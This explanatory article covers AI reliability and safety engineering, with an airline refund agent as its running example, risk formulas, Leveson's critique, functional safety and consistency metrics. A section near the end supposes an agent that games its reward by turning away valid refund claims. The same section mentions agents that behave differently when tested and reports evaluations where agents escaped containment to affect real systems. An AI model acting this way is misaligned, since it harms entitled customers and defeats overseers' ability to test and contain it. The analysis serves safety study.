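# Reliability as a precondition for safety in AI systems, and how tests are chosen by risk

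## What do reliability, safety and risk mean for an AI system?

Reliability is the probability that a system performs its intended function over a stated period or number of uses, under stated conditions. Safety is freedom from unacceptable risk of harm. Engineers assess both before people come to depend on a machine, and certification in aviation, nuclear power and car-making has long been based on them. Researchers, standards bodies and regulators now apply the same ideas to artificial intelligence (AI) systems, which produce predictions, recommendations or decisions from patterns learned in data. They need both concepts to decide whether a system that sometimes fails is fit for a safety-critical task, and which tests it should pass first.

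An airline's AI agent can illustrate these terms. An AI agent is a program built around a language model that uses software tools as well as writing text. When customers ask this one for refunds, it looks up the booking, applies the refund policy and sends the money. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) imagine an agent of this kind and give it rules. It must verify a caller's identity before it opens an account, never reveal another customer's personal information, and pass any refund above $500 to a supervisor.

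### Failure and reliability

A failure is a departure from the intended function, so someone has to write that function down before testing starts. Paying $200 where the policy allows $150 is a failure, and so is paying the right sum to the right person without checking who they are. Rabanser and colleagues describe a similar lapse during a booking change, where the caller volunteers a booking reference and the agent skips the identity check. The caller turns out to be the account holder, so nobody loses anything, but an impostor who guessed a reference could exploit the same gap.

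Each request to the agent is a demand, an occasion on which the system has to perform its function. If the agent fails on one demand in a thousand, and failures are independent, the probability of getting through *n* demands without a failure is 0.999ⁿ, which is about 90% for 100 refunds and about 37% for 1,000. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) defines reliability in this way, as the probability of failure-free operation over a specified number of future tasks. Its method is limited to tasks that each start in a fresh session. An agent with a memory can carry an error from one customer to the next, and in that case the formula no longer holds.

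### What a reliability claim has to contain

An airline that advertises its agent only as "99.9% reliable" has not given customers enough information to judge that claim. In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) hold that a reliability claim is valid only if it includes a failure definition, an operating envelope and evidence, which they call the "reliability triangle".

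The definition of failure comes first because it determines what is counted. If the airline counts only wrong amounts, its figure will omit skipped identity checks. Pan and colleagues want the definition to cover wrong outcomes and unacceptable processes, such as policy violations, unauthorised actions and privacy breaches. They also count it as a success when a system detects that its reasoning is incomplete and hands the case to a person. If the airline scored every such handover as a failure, it would reward the system for guessing.

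The operating envelope is the set of users, inputs, tools and surroundings for which the claim holds. Suppose the agent fails on 1% of requests for single tickets and 10% of requests for group bookings. If 90% of requests are for single tickets, it fails on 1.9% of all requests. In a holiday season when half the requests are for group bookings, it fails on 5.5%, even though the software is the same. Engineers call this mix of demands the operational profile, and Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues include it in their definition of reliability because of this effect.

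Evidence consists of test results from before the launch and monitoring records from after it, all for one configuration of the system. If the airline replaces the model, rewrites its instructions or connects a new payment tool, the old results may no longer apply, so Pan and colleagues ask the airline to document the change and retest whatever the change affects.

### Accuracy, robustness and security

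Developers usually report accuracy, the share of correct answers on a benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks). Accuracy describes past performance on those tasks, which may not resemble what customers will ask, as Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues point out. It does not show how uncertain future performance is. It also depends on the answer key. Earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26.

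Two agents with equal accuracy can also behave very differently. One agent with 60% accuracy handles the same 60% of requests correctly every time and always fails on the rest, so the airline can learn which requests it fails on and send them to staff. Another succeeds on any given request six times in ten. In an illustration by Rabanser and colleagues, such an agent approves a refund request on three attempts and denies the identical request on two. The second agent lacks consistency, one of several properties that reliability researchers measure separately.

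Robustness means keeping performance when inputs, tools or surroundings change. A robust refund agent gives the same answer to "cancel my subscription" and "end my plan", and keeps working when the booking database starts to return dates in another format. An agent can be reliable within a narrow range of conditions but not robust to changes beyond it. Rabanser and colleagues, however, treat robustness as one dimension of reliability, while the older engineering definition of reliability covers only the probability of performing a function under stated conditions.

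Security is a system's resistance to people who want it to go wrong. An ordinary customer finds a weakness by chance, but a fraudster searches for one, and after finding a phrase that makes the agent skip the identity check, will use it every time. The failure rate in ordinary traffic is therefore a poor guide to what an attacker could achieve. Security analysis starts from an explicit account of the attacker, whereas Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues note that analysts can study reliability in settings where nobody intends harm.

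### The model and the system around it

To pay a refund, the language model inside the refund agent needs a chat window, a booking database, the text of the refund policy and a payment tool, plus a supervisor for amounts above $500. In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) propose that a model consists of trained parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and an architecture (the arrangement of calculations that uses them), and that a system consists of the model plus other components, including an interface for inputs and outputs. They reviewed 896 academic records and more than 80 policy and standards documents, and found that existing definitions often leave the boundary between models and systems unclear.

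European law makes a similar distinction between models and systems. According to the recitals (explanatory preamble) of the European Union's AI Act, reproduced in *AI Act Documents*, models are essential components of AI systems but are not systems on their own. The European Commission adds that an AI agent will typically count as a system, because it usually has some form of interface.

The distinction matters for testing because a system can fail while each part appears to work. Pan and colleagues describe a maintenance assistant that retrieves an outdated procedure; the language model presents it as current, and a technician follows it. The refund agent could fail in the same way by retrieving last year's policy. The distinction also matters for blame. Sun and colleagues cite a Chinese case in which a court convicted the developers of AlienChat, a chatbot application, of producing obscene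 material. The court faulted the developers rather than the underlying model because it found that components they had added elicited the output.

Human reviewers are part of the system too. Rabanser and colleagues observe that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant when a person approves its output, yet unacceptable when it acts alone. Approval only helps if the person checks the output, so a supervisor who approves every large refund without reading it adds no protection.

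### Harm, hazard, risk and safety

Harm is injury or damage to people, including violations of their rights. Older safety standards define it more narrowly. In ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide from the two international bodies for technical standards, harm covers people's health, property and the environment. Documents written for AI also cover rights. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), a voluntary guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology that NIST is now revising, includes threats to civil liberties and rights among the negative impacts to manage. The AI Act's definition of "serious incidents", on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, includes breaches of legal obligations that protect fundamental rights, as well as deaths and serious damage to property. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation,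 also includes human rights violations in its definition of an AI incident, presented in *Name it to tame it*. A refund agent that shows one customer's travel history to another has therefore done harm, even if no money moves.

A hazard is a state of the system or its surroundings that can lead to harm. The agent fails when it skips the identity check, and the resulting state, in which an unverified caller has access to an account, is a hazard. Harm follows only if the caller is an impostor who uses that access. Many failures, such as a misspelt greeting, create no hazard.

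Severity is how bad the harm is. A refund that is a few dollars short is a minor harm that a second payment can repair. Revealing a travel history to a stranger is more severe because it can't be undone. Severity also depends on how many people are affected. An error in the policy text, for example, reaches every customer to whom that rule applies.

Risk combines the two quantities:

**risk = likelihood of harm × severity of harm**

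ISO/IEC and the AI Act both define risk as a combination of probability and severity, and the simplest way to combine them is to multiply. Suppose the agent miscalculates one refund in 100, at an average loss of $20, and pays an impostor once in 10,000 refunds, at an average loss of $2,000. Each risk comes to 20 cents per refund. Few airlines would treat them alike, since the second involves fraud against a customer and an exposed account. Rabanser and colleagues similarly leave safety out of their overall reliability score because an average can hide a rare catastrophe. The formula is even harder to apply to harms without a price. Rabanser and colleagues give violations of low, medium and high severity the weights 0.25, 0.5 and 1, which are judgements that another assessor could reasonably make differently.

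The likelihood in the formula is the likelihood of harm, which may be far lower than the likelihood of failure. According to ISO/IEC, it depends on how exposed people are to the hazard, whether a hazardous event occurs, and whether anyone can avoid or limit the harm. For example, an airline that holds each payment for a day so that staff can stop a wrong one lowers the risk without making the agent more reliable.

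ISO/IEC define safety as "freedom from risk which is not tolerable". They note that the public often misunderstands "safe" to mean protected from every hazard, when every product carries some residual risk even after all protective measures are in place. Safety is also a property of the whole system. Courtois (1997), in *Safety, Reliability and Software Based System Requirements*, reports that nuclear engineers normally use the term "safety" only for the plant and speak of the reliability of its computers. In that usage, "safe" would describe the airline's refund service and "reliable" the agent that performs part of it. An unreliable agent does not necessarily make the service unsafe. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues note that a system can fail often and still be safe if its design keeps those failures from causing catastrophic harm.

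Safety functions and safe states help keep a system's failures from causing harm. A safety function is a function whose failure can directly raise the risk of harm, such as the identity check. A safe state is a condition the system can fall back to without causing harm. For a doubtful refund, the system might hold the money until a member of staff has looked at the case.

### False positives and false negatives

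Many AI systems sort cases into two groups, and they can err in two directions. Suppose the airline adds a check that flags refund requests as fraudulent, and the agent refuses whatever the check flags. A false positive is a flag on a genuine request. A false negative is a fraudulent request that passes. Take 10,000 requests, of which 100 are fraudulent, and a check that wrongly flags 2% of the genuine requests and misses 20% of the fraudulent ones:

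| | Flag | No flag |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent requests (100) | 80 correct refusals | 20 false negatives |
| Genuine requests (9,900) | 198 false positives | 9,702 correct payments |

The check makes 218 errors, so its accuracy is 97.8%. If the airline switched it off and paid everyone, it would make only 100 errors and reach 99% accuracy, but it would pay every fraudster. The airline cannot use accuracy alone to choose between these options, because accuracy gives both kinds of error the same weight.

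The two errors rarely cost the same, and the costs often fall on different people. If each refund is worth $200, the false negatives cost the airline $4,000, while the false positives withhold $39,600 from customers who are entitled to it. A stricter check would catch more fraud but also refuse more honest customers. Which error counts as a false positive depends on what the system is built to detect. If it were built to detect valid requests, paying a fraudster would be the false positive.

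### Why learned systems are hard to specify

An engineer can write down what a relay must do at every voltage and test it against that list, but nobody can do this for the refund agent, because customers may write anything and the people who wrote the policy did not foresee every case. NIST lists the difficulty of "determining what to test" among the ways AI differs from traditional software. It also warns that the ground truth, the correct answer a tester would compare an output with, may not exist or may not be available.

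The outputs can also vary when the request is the same. Language models normally choose among likely next words with some randomness, which developers control through a setting called temperature. Rabanser and colleagues set it to zero wherever a model allowed this and ran every task five times, yet agents that could solve a task often did not solve it in all five runs. Part of the reason is that computers round numbers as they calculate, and the rounding depends on the order of the operations, which can change with how busy the server is. One successful refund in a test is therefore weak evidence that the next identical request will succeed.

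An AI system can later become less reliable because its inputs drift, as when the airline introduces a new type of fare or fraudsters change their methods. An agent that met its target in spring can miss it by autumn with no change to its code or parameters. *Ensuring AI's trustworthiness*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site, likens this decline to the wear-out phase of a machine's life, because performance degrades as new data move beyond what the system learned in training.

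## Can an AI system be safe without being reliable, and is reliability enough?

An AI system cannot be safe if it often fails at a task on which people's safety depends, even if its developers mean it to behave well. Some safety engineers reject any general link between reliability and safety. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who studies accidents, holds that a system can have either property without the other. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because they differ over what counts as the system and as a failure.

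The argument that safety requires reliability has three steps. Limiting risk means limiting failures. Calling a system safe is a prediction about its behaviour, and test results can support that prediction only if the system behaves consistently. Any safeguard that makes up for an unreliable system must itself be reliable.

### How a limit on risk limits failures

Most systems can fail in several ways, which engineers call failure modes. Each mode has a probability per demand (p), a chance of leading to harm when it occurs (h) and a severity (s). The expected harm per demand is the sum over all the modes:

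**expected harm per demand = p₁h₁s₁ + p₂h₂s₂ + … + pₙhₙsₙ**

Suppose the airline's refund agent misspells a greeting once in 50 requests, miscalculates a refund once in 100 and skips the identity check once in 500. Misspelt greetings harm nobody, so they add nothing to the expected harm. If staff correct half of the miscalculated refunds and the others cost $20 each, miscalculation adds 10 cents per request. If one in 20 unchecked callers is an impostor who takes $2,000, skipped checks add 20 cents per request, which is two-thirds of the total even though they are the rarest failure.

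An airline that sets a limit on this total also limits how often each harmful failure may occur, unless it can lower h or s instead. The effect is easiest to see with a single failure mode. Suppose that harm may occur at most once in 100,000 demands, that a person reviews every output, and that every error the reviewer misses does harm. If the reviewer catches a share c of the errors, the failure rate must satisfy

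**p × (1 − c) ≤ 1/100,000**

| Share of errors the reviewer catches | Highest acceptable failure rate |
|---|---|
| None | 1 in 100,000 demands |
| 50% | 1 in 50,000 |
| 90% | 1 in 10,000 |
| 99% | 1 in 1,000 |

A good reviewer therefore lets the AI fail much more often without exceeding the limit on harm. But if the reviewer's catch rate drops from 90% to 50%, a system that fails once in 10,000 demands does harm once in 20,000, five times the limit, even though the AI hasn't changed. The allowed failure rate also covers all harmful failures combined. If the agent can pay the wrong person or reveal the wrong travel history, and the reviewer catches 90% of both errors, the two together can occur at most once in 10,000 demands.

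This calculation does not include the developers' intentions. An agent they trained to be honest and considerate still exposes customers' accounts if it skips the identity check too often.

### Why a safety claim needs behaviour that repeats

To call a system safe is to predict how it will handle demands it has not yet faced. Tests support that prediction only to the extent that the system's behaviour in service resembles its behaviour in the tests. If the refund agent checks every caller's identity in 1,000 test calls, but its behaviour in testing is unrelated to its behaviour in service, the airline has learned nothing about whether the agent will check the next caller's identity.

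To predict how often the agent will fail, the airline needs the failure rate to be stable in known conditions, but it doesn't need the agent to do the same thing every time. An agent that errs at random on 1% of requests is inconsistent, yet a long enough test will show a failure rate near 1%. The airline can plan for that rate as long as it doesn't change unpredictably.

Conditions can change without anyone noticing that the change matters. In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) recount how Boeing persuaded itself, and argued to regulators, that a subsystem's success in an existing military tanker was sufficient evidence for adding it to the 737 MAX-8 airliner. The airliner's version had key differences, so the tanker's record, even if accurate, was evidence about a different system. Boeing did not tell pilots about the differences, and a series of fatal accidents followed.

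Some AI systems now alter themselves during use. Pan and colleagues discuss systems that use their own experience to make lasting changes to their parameters, which affect both how well they perform and how they make later improvements. Pan and colleagues' rule that a changed system needs new tests then applies to every lasting change a system makes to itself.

This part of the argument shows only that nobody can justify calling an unpredictable system safe, not that the system will do harm. An untested agent might go for years without hurting anyone. But the distinction matters little when deciding whether to use the agent, because the airline can't tell whether it is safe or has just been lucky.

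### Why safeguards must be reliable too

A reviewer, a spending cap or a second AI system can make up for an unreliable agent, but only if that safeguard reliably catches the agent's failures. If the airline's agent failed on half of all demands, with the same limit of one harm in 100,000, the safeguard could miss no more than one in 50,000 of those failures. A cap in ordinary payment software might manage that for oversized refunds, but a human reviewer almost certainly could not.

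Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) similarly argue in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* that adding a barrier creates another possible path to an accident, one that includes the barrier's failure. Sometimes the safeguard causes the accident. In 1966, a piece of zirconium that engineers had installed as an extra safety feature in the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan broke off and stopped the flow of coolant, and part of the core melted.

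Human review can fail less visibly. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) argues that reviewers who lack time, evidence, authority or organisational support may stay formally "in the loop" while adding little control. It recommends assessing reviewers' power to intervene, through measures such as a minimum time for each review and a usable way to override the system, instead of counting completed reviews.

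The calculation has to use the reviewer's catch rate for the errors that this agent makes. Suppose the airline replaces the reviewer with a second AI agent that caught 90% of errors in a general test. If both agents run on the same model, they may misread the same sentence of the refund policy, and the second will then approve the refunds that the first got wrong. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents built on the same model tended strongly to fail together, so engineers cannot simply multiply their failure rates. Dulac and colleagues give an older example from aviation, in which having three engines gave little protection against a mistake that affected all of them. A Lockheed L-1011 flying out of Miami lost oil pressure in all three engines at once because mechanics had left the sealing rings off the oil plugs of each one.

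Designers can avoid part of this problem by removing the hazard. Dulac and colleagues rank duplicate parts and protection systems among the least effective and most expensive ways to design for safety, and prefer measures such as replacing a dangerous material with a harmless one. The airline could pay refunds only to the card that bought the ticket. An impostor who got past the identity check would then gain no money, so the agent could skip more checks without raising the risk of theft. The payment rule would still have to work, but engineers can test a few lines of conventional code far more thoroughly than a language model. The rule would not stop the impostor from reading the customer's travel history, so the identity check would matter as much as before for protecting that information.

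Agents in current use still need such measures. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, found that existing techniques can reduce failure rates but even leading agents were unreliable enough to pose risks and limit their use in many contexts.

### Reliability at the base of the NIST framework

The US AI Risk Management Framework puts reliability in a similar position. Its chapter *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (NIST, 2023) lists seven characteristics of a trustworthy AI system, the first of which is that the system is "valid and reliable". The other six concern safety, security, openness and accountability, explanations of the system's output, privacy, and fairness.

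NIST calls "valid and reliable" a necessary condition of trustworthiness and draws it as the base for the other characteristics. A system is valid if objective evidence shows that it meets the requirements of a specific intended use. NIST reasons that deploying systems that are inaccurate, unreliable or poorly suited to conditions beyond their training creates risks and adds to existing ones.

In the diagram, reliability is necessary for trustworthiness, which is broader than safety, so the diagram supports a weaker claim than the argument from risk does. A refund agent that froze on every second request and harmed nobody would be safe by most definitions, but no airline would trust it with its customers. NIST also says that addressing the characteristics one at a time will not make a system trustworthy, and it counts a highly secure but unfair system as undesirable. The framework therefore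 does not support the idea that reliability is enough. NIST (2026) released a draft successor, SI Risk Management Framework 2.0, for public comment in December 2026, where SI stands for super intelligence.

### Leveson's objection and systems that fail safely

In *Engineering a Safer World* (2012), Leveson argues that "high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety". She rejects what she describes as one of the most pervasive assumptions in engineering, that accidents will not happen if components and systems do not fail. She uses the usual engineering definition of reliability. She defines safety as the absence of accidents, and an accident as any unplanned and unacceptable loss, including the loss of a spacecraft as well as the loss of life.

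Her argument that safety doesn't require reliability starts with fail-safe systems, which are designed to fail into a safe state. Morgan (2018), in *New paper on MISRA C*, a discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers, gives the example of an airliner that won't power up properly and sits on the tarmac, which is unreliable but safe. Courtois describes the protection relays that guard the power supplies of a nuclear reactor's emergency equipment against surges. Depending on a relay's role in the plant, its failure to trip may still leave the plant in a safe state, and engineers then need not count that failure as a safety problem.

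These examples show that a system can be safe without being reliable, which is consistent with the calculation of expected harm. A failure that always ends in a safe state, such as the misspelt greeting, has no chance of doing harm, so h is zero and the limit on risk puts no limit on p.

The strength of the objection depends on whether the system has a safe state. An airliner has one on the tarmac but not at cruising altitude, where its crew cannot make it safe by switching it off. Courtois lists aircraft flight control and systems that assist operators as applications without a safe state, and notes that engineers find hazards much harder to identify in them. Even on the ground, stopping is harmless only if nobody urgently needs the service. A patient can die because an ambulance will not start. Similarly, the refund agent can usually hold a doubtful payment without hurting anyone, but not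 if the customer is stranded abroad and needs the money for a flight home.

### Accidents in which every part works

Leveson's case that reliability is not enough is stronger. *White Paper on Approaches to Safety Engineering* (Leveson, 2003) describes an accident at a chemical reactor in England. A computer controlled the flow of catalyst into the reactor and of cooling water to a condenser. The programmers were told that if a fault occurred anywhere in the plant, the software should leave all the controls as they were and sound an alarm. One day a sensor signalled low oil in a gearbox just after the computer had added catalyst and started to increase the cooling water. As instructed, the software sounded the alarm and held the water at its low initial flow. The reactor overheated, a relief valve lifted, and the contents escaped into the atmosphere.

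The sensor and the software had both worked as specified, and a more reliable computer would have followed the same instruction. Leveson argues that engineers who had known of this sequence would have changed the design so that the water valve opened before the catalyst valve, instead of trying to estimate the sequence's probability.

*Engineering a Safer World* gives a similar explanation for the loss of the Mars Polar Lander, a NASA spacecraft. Its landing legs produced spurious signals as they unfolded, which was expected. The software treated the signals as a landing, as its specification required, and shut down the engines while the craft was still descending. Leveson calls events like these component interaction accidents and thinks they are becoming more common as systems grow too complex for designers to foresee how all the parts will affect one another.

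Her other main example, a ferry disaster, is less clear-cut. The *Herald of Free Enterprise* left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. She says the people responsible for ship design, harbour design, scheduling and operation each decided "reliably" on the information they had. But the doors were open because the crew member who should have closed them was asleep, and most people would call that a failure. The example is more persuasive about remedies, because a ship with a different design might have survived the same lapse. The captain could not see the doors from the wheelhouse and had no indicator light for them, and the open car deck let water spread from side to side.

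AI systems can also go wrong by meeting a bad specification. Kroll and colleagues cite a model that US healthcare providers used to allocate extra care to high-risk patients. The developers used patients' past healthcare costs to measure how ill they were. Because of structural inequalities, Black patients spend far less on healthcare than others with equivalent conditions, so the model systematically underestimated their needs. The developers were worried about bias but did not see that their choice of measure introduced it. Predicting costs more reliably would not have helped, because costs did not accurately reflect patients' needs.

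All these cases involve harm that the earlier formula leaves out, since it covers only harm that follows a failure. A full account has to include the harm that a system does while it works as specified:

**total expected harm = harm from failures + harm from operation as specified**

Better reliability reduces the harm from failures, but even a system that never fails can exceed the limit on harm if it regularly does harm while following its specification.

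### Fuses and the limits of better components

Courtois borrows an example from *Safeware*, a book by Leveson, to show that making a part more reliable sometimes achieves little. Engineers estimate that a domestic fuse fails once in one to ten million years of use. A fuse can also be wrongly calibrated, or a householder can replace it with copper wire, and these errors are estimated to occur once in a thousand years of use.

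With the higher of the two failure rates, the combined frequency is 0.001001 per year. A fuse ten times more reliable would lower it to 0.0010001, or by less than 0.1%. Preventing half of the human errors would lower the combined frequency by almost 50%. Courtois concludes that further improvements to the fuse would never make its use safer, which is true for practical purposes.

The same figures also show why reliability matters up to a point. If fuses failed once in ten years, fuse failures would be a hundred times as common as the human errors, and improving the fuse would be the obvious first step. Reliability stops being worth improving once another cause of harm dominates. An airline could reach that point if its AI agent skipped one identity check in a million while staff gave out account details to anyone who called.

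Making a component more reliable can make the system more dangerous. *Engineering a Safer World* describes a pressure tank that engineers strengthen so that it bursts less often. When it does burst, the pressure is higher and the damage may be greater. In the formula, the stronger tank has a lower p and a higher s, so expected harm can rise or fall.

### The reply from functional safety

Leveson rejects a rule about all systems, and one counterexample is enough to refute such a rule. Sherwood (2018), in *Relationship of reliability and safety*, quotes another engineer, Stefan Winter, who pointed out that one counterexample would also refute the claim that reliability is never necessary for safety.

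Morgan generally accepts that safety and reliability are different properties, but sees a direct connection between them for functions that exist only for safety. For example, some factory machines stand behind a light curtain, a set of beams that a person breaks by reaching in. A controller must then cut the power to the machine. If it doesn't do this reliably, people will lose limbs or die.

In *New paper on MISRA C*, Ladkin (2018) agrees with Leveson that many people confuse safety with reliability. But he points out that IEC 61508, the international standard for functional safety, explicitly equates a system's safety with the reliability of its safety functions, which reduce otherwise intolerable risks. Many engineers who work on civil safety systems must comply with this standard or one derived from it.

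On this view, the claim that reliability is necessary for safety applies to safety functions, and the risk determines how reliable each one has to be. In Courtois's account of nuclear plants, engineers derive the highest acceptable probability of failure on demand from the safety case for the whole plant and the consequences of a failure. A back-up may need much less reliability than the main system. If the main protection fails on one demand in 1,000 and the plant can accept one unprotected demand in 100,000, an independent back-up may fail once in 100. How a society decides which risks are tolerable is a separate question.

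Leveson opposes the standard's approach, and according to Ladkin she once described it on the mailing list as "dangerous". Her reactor example suggests a reason for concern, which is that engineers can make a safety function reliable only if they know they need it. Nobody at the English plant had specified that cooling must continue during an alarm if catalyst has just been added. A list of safety functions can cover only hazards that someone foresaw. The reply therefore answers her argument that reliability isn't necessary for safety, but not her argument that it isn't sufficient.

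### Is the reply a tautology?

As a general statement, the claim that safety functions must be reliable is a tautology, or very close to one. A safety function is one whose failure can directly raise the risk of harm, and safety is freedom from unacceptable risk. By definition, then, a system is unsafe if its safety functions fail often enough to make the risk unacceptable, and an airline that learned only this would know nothing new about its agent.

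Operators sometimes prevent an accident by ignoring a procedure that is wrong for the situation. Some researchers who study organisations with good safety records call such operators reliable. Dulac and colleagues object that these operators were safe but unreliable, because they did not follow the procedure. Their objection matters because if "reliable" can describe anything that turned out to prevent an accident, no accident could count as evidence against the value of reliability.

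The claim becomes more specific when someone applies it to a particular system. Which functions affect safety is a fact about the system and its surroundings, and people can be wrong about it. The same language model may have no safety functions when it suggests films, but it has several when it pays refunds. Once the airline has set its limit, the required failure rate is also a matter of fact, because it depends on how many unchecked callers are impostors and how many errors the reviewer catches. The result is a statement that a test can show to be false, such as "the agent skips the identity check less than once in 10,000 calls".

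Applied this way, the claim also rules out some common defences of an unreliable system. If the agent skips the check once in 500 calls, high average accuracy on other tasks does not make up for it. The airline has to improve the check, add a safeguard or remove the hazard.

### How both sides can be right

Nuclear engineers avoid much of the dispute by using "safety" only for the plant and "reliability" only for the computers in it. Courtois reasons that, in this usage, unreliability is a departure from specified behaviour, while a breach of safety involves behaviour that was unspecified or inadequately specified.

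A reactor's protection system, whose main function is to shut the reactor down when necessary and keep it in a safe state, illustrates both claims. If the software fails to do this too often, the plant is unsafe, which is consistent with the claim that reliability is necessary. The plant is also unsafe, as Leveson maintains, if the software always meets its specification but the specification omits a dangerous condition. The necessity claim is about a component with a known job in a particular plant, while Leveson's thesis is about plants in general.

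The usage also implies an order of work. First, engineers who understand the plant identify the events that could endanger people and turn these into requirements for the protection system. They choose between software, hardware and hydraulics only after that, and then show that the chosen technology meets the requirements reliably. Courtois believes this order could have prevented the accidents with the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that killed and injured patients in the 1980s. If the software designers had received a full description of how the machine could fail and how operators might misuse its controls, they could have built in adequate protection.

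AI developers cannot follow this order exactly because it relies on a complete specification, which an agent that answers free text does not have. Courtois concedes that even for conventional software, the first version of a specification will contain omissions and inconsistencies, which the software team must report to the system engineers. With a learned system, much of this reporting has to continue after launch, when customers make requests that no one anticipated.

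Kroll and colleagues apply the distinction between plant and component to AI. They treat a model's results on tests of accuracy, robustness, fairness and even "alignment" (how far its behaviour matches what people want from it) as properties of a component. They consider such results necessary for responsible design but not enough to establish safety. They argue that a large general-purpose model has the same problem even though it replaces many parts with one, because the interactions remain inside a component that engineers find harder to take apart.

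### Agents that dependably pursue the wrong goal

Conventional components can follow a bad instruction, but an AI agent can also work towards a goal its users do not share, and adapt its actions to reach it. Suppose the airline trains its refund agent by rewarding it for closing cases quickly, and the agent learns that the fastest way to close a valid claim is to discourage the customer. It turns away the same claims every time, however customers phrase them, and accurately predicts which cases will close. Its consistency, robustness and calibration would all look excellent, yet it would turn away more valid claims than an erratic agent with the same goal, which would pay some by mistake.

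Rabanser and colleagues warn that an agent can score well on all three of those properties while pursuing goals that conflict with what the user intended. Their reliability metrics, which the next section describes, are not meant to measure whether an agent has the right values.

If the airline defined the refund agent's function as "pay every valid refund", each discouraged customer would count as a failure and the agent would prove very unreliable. The danger comes from goals that the definition of failure does not cover, and from agents that behave differently when they are being tested. Such agents undermine the assumption that behaviour in testing resembles behaviour in service, and running more of the same tests would not restore it.

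Safeguards also become harder to assess. A reviewer's 90% catch rate is based on experience with ordinary mistakes, which nobody is trying to hide. An agent pursuing a goal may find a route the safeguard doesn't cover. Pan and colleagues discuss cybersecurity evaluations in which agents got past their intended containment or used available network access to affect real systems. The evaluators had reduced or disabled the ordinary safeguards at the time. Pan and colleagues see failures at several levels, from the unguarded route out of the test environment to weak oversight of the evaluation.

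They advise describing an agent's work as carefully as one would for a junior operator, and restricting its powers as if it were an untrusted account. The restrictions should be permissions and independent checks that the agent cannot waive. For the refund agent, separate software would have to verify the caller's identity before the payment tool responded, whatever the agent had concluded.

Rabanser and colleagues warn that developers could optimise for reliability scores without correcting the underlying faults, which would create a false sense of security. They also warn that companies could use good scores to justify releasing an agent too early, if they treated reliability as sufficient rather than necessary. They want reliability testing to supplement human oversight, trials in isolated environments and monitoring for incidents.

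### Tools that are harmful when they work

Some tools cause harm by working as intended. For example, a government might use a face-matching system to find and punish people who attended a lawful protest. A more accurate system may accuse fewer bystanders by mistake, but it also exposes more protesters to punishment. If 1,000 people attended, raising the share identified from half to 99% would put 990 of them in danger instead of 500.

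Making the system more reliable raises the risk to the protesters because they are harmed when it works as intended. The word "failure" obscures this because it means not doing what the operator wants. An assessment that measured only how often the system did what the government wanted would count the change as an improvement.

*Engineering a Safer World* describes a related conflict in nuclear weapons, where the most effective design protections against accidental detonation also make a bomb less likely to detonate when its owners need it to. Engineers can try to balance these goals, but the surest way to prevent an accident is not to build the bomb. Leveson argues more generally that when a system's mission conflicts with a safety constraint, the best way to enforce the constraint may be not to build or operate the system.

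## How is the reliability of an AI system measured?

Engineers traditionally measure reliability by running a system on the demands it will meet in service and counting its failures. This is hard for an agent that answers free text, because nobody can list its demands in advance and people disagree over what counts as a failure. Rabanser and colleagues therefore measure several properties of an agent's behaviour instead of one probability of failure. They surveyed practice in aviation, nuclear power, car-making and other safety-critical industries and found four recurring concerns, which they call consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. They offer their metrics as a working way to measure reliability and do not propose a new definition of it.

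There are twelve metrics, each scored from 0 to 1, where 1 is best. They are meant to be independent of accuracy, so a weak agent can score well on some of them and a capable agent can score badly.

### Consistency

Suppose the airline tests two refund agents on 100 requests, repeating each request several times, and both succeed on 80% of runs. The steady agent always handles the same 80 requests correctly and always fails on the other 20. The erratic agent handles every request correctly four times in five. To tell them apart, Rabanser and colleagues take the share of runs on which an agent succeeds at a task (p) and calculate

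**outcome consistency = (2p − 1)², averaged over all tasks**

For the steady agent, p is either 1 or 0, so every task scores 1. For the erratic agent, p is 0.8 and every task scores 0.36. An agent that succeeds on exactly half of its runs at every task gets the lowest possible score, 0.

An outcome consistency score means little without the agent's accuracy, because an agent that always fails gets the same result every time and so also scores 1. In Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, a dashboard that the same researchers maintain, the least accurate agent succeeds on only 16.7% of tasks but has an outcome consistency of 0.80, the fifth highest of 15.

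The researchers corrected this metric after four readers found a mistake in an early version of the paper. The old formula gave zero to any task on which the runs did not all succeed or all fail, so the erratic agent would have scored 0 instead of 0.36. The new formula describes the observed runs accurately, but with few runs it tends to overstate how consistent an agent will be in future. If each task has K independent runs, each with probability p of success, the expected score is (2p − 1)² + 4p(1 − p)/K. With five runs, the erratic agent will score about 0.49 on average. An agent that succeeds at random half the time will average about 0.2 rather than 0, so the lowest outcome consistency on the dashboard, 0.55, is closer to chance than it looks.

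A repeated-success rate, written pass^k, is easier to interpret. It is the probability that an agent succeeds on all k attempts at a task. Pan and colleagues also recommend reporting this rate, because averages measure capability rather than reliability. If runs are independent, an agent that succeeds 90% of the time on every request has only a 35% chance of succeeding ten times in a row. If it instead always succeeds on the same 90% of requests and always fails on the rest, its ten-run success rate is 90%. An average success rate of 90% can therefore mean a ten-run rate anywhere from 35% to 90%.

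Researchers also report pass@k, the probability of at least one success in k attempts. For the airline's two agents, and treating the erratic agent's runs as independent, the measures compare as follows:

| | Steady agent | Erratic agent |
|---|---|---|
| Average success rate | 80% | 80% |
| Outcome consistency | 1 | 0.36 |
| At least one success in five runs | 80% | 99.97% |
| Success on all five runs | 80% | 33% |

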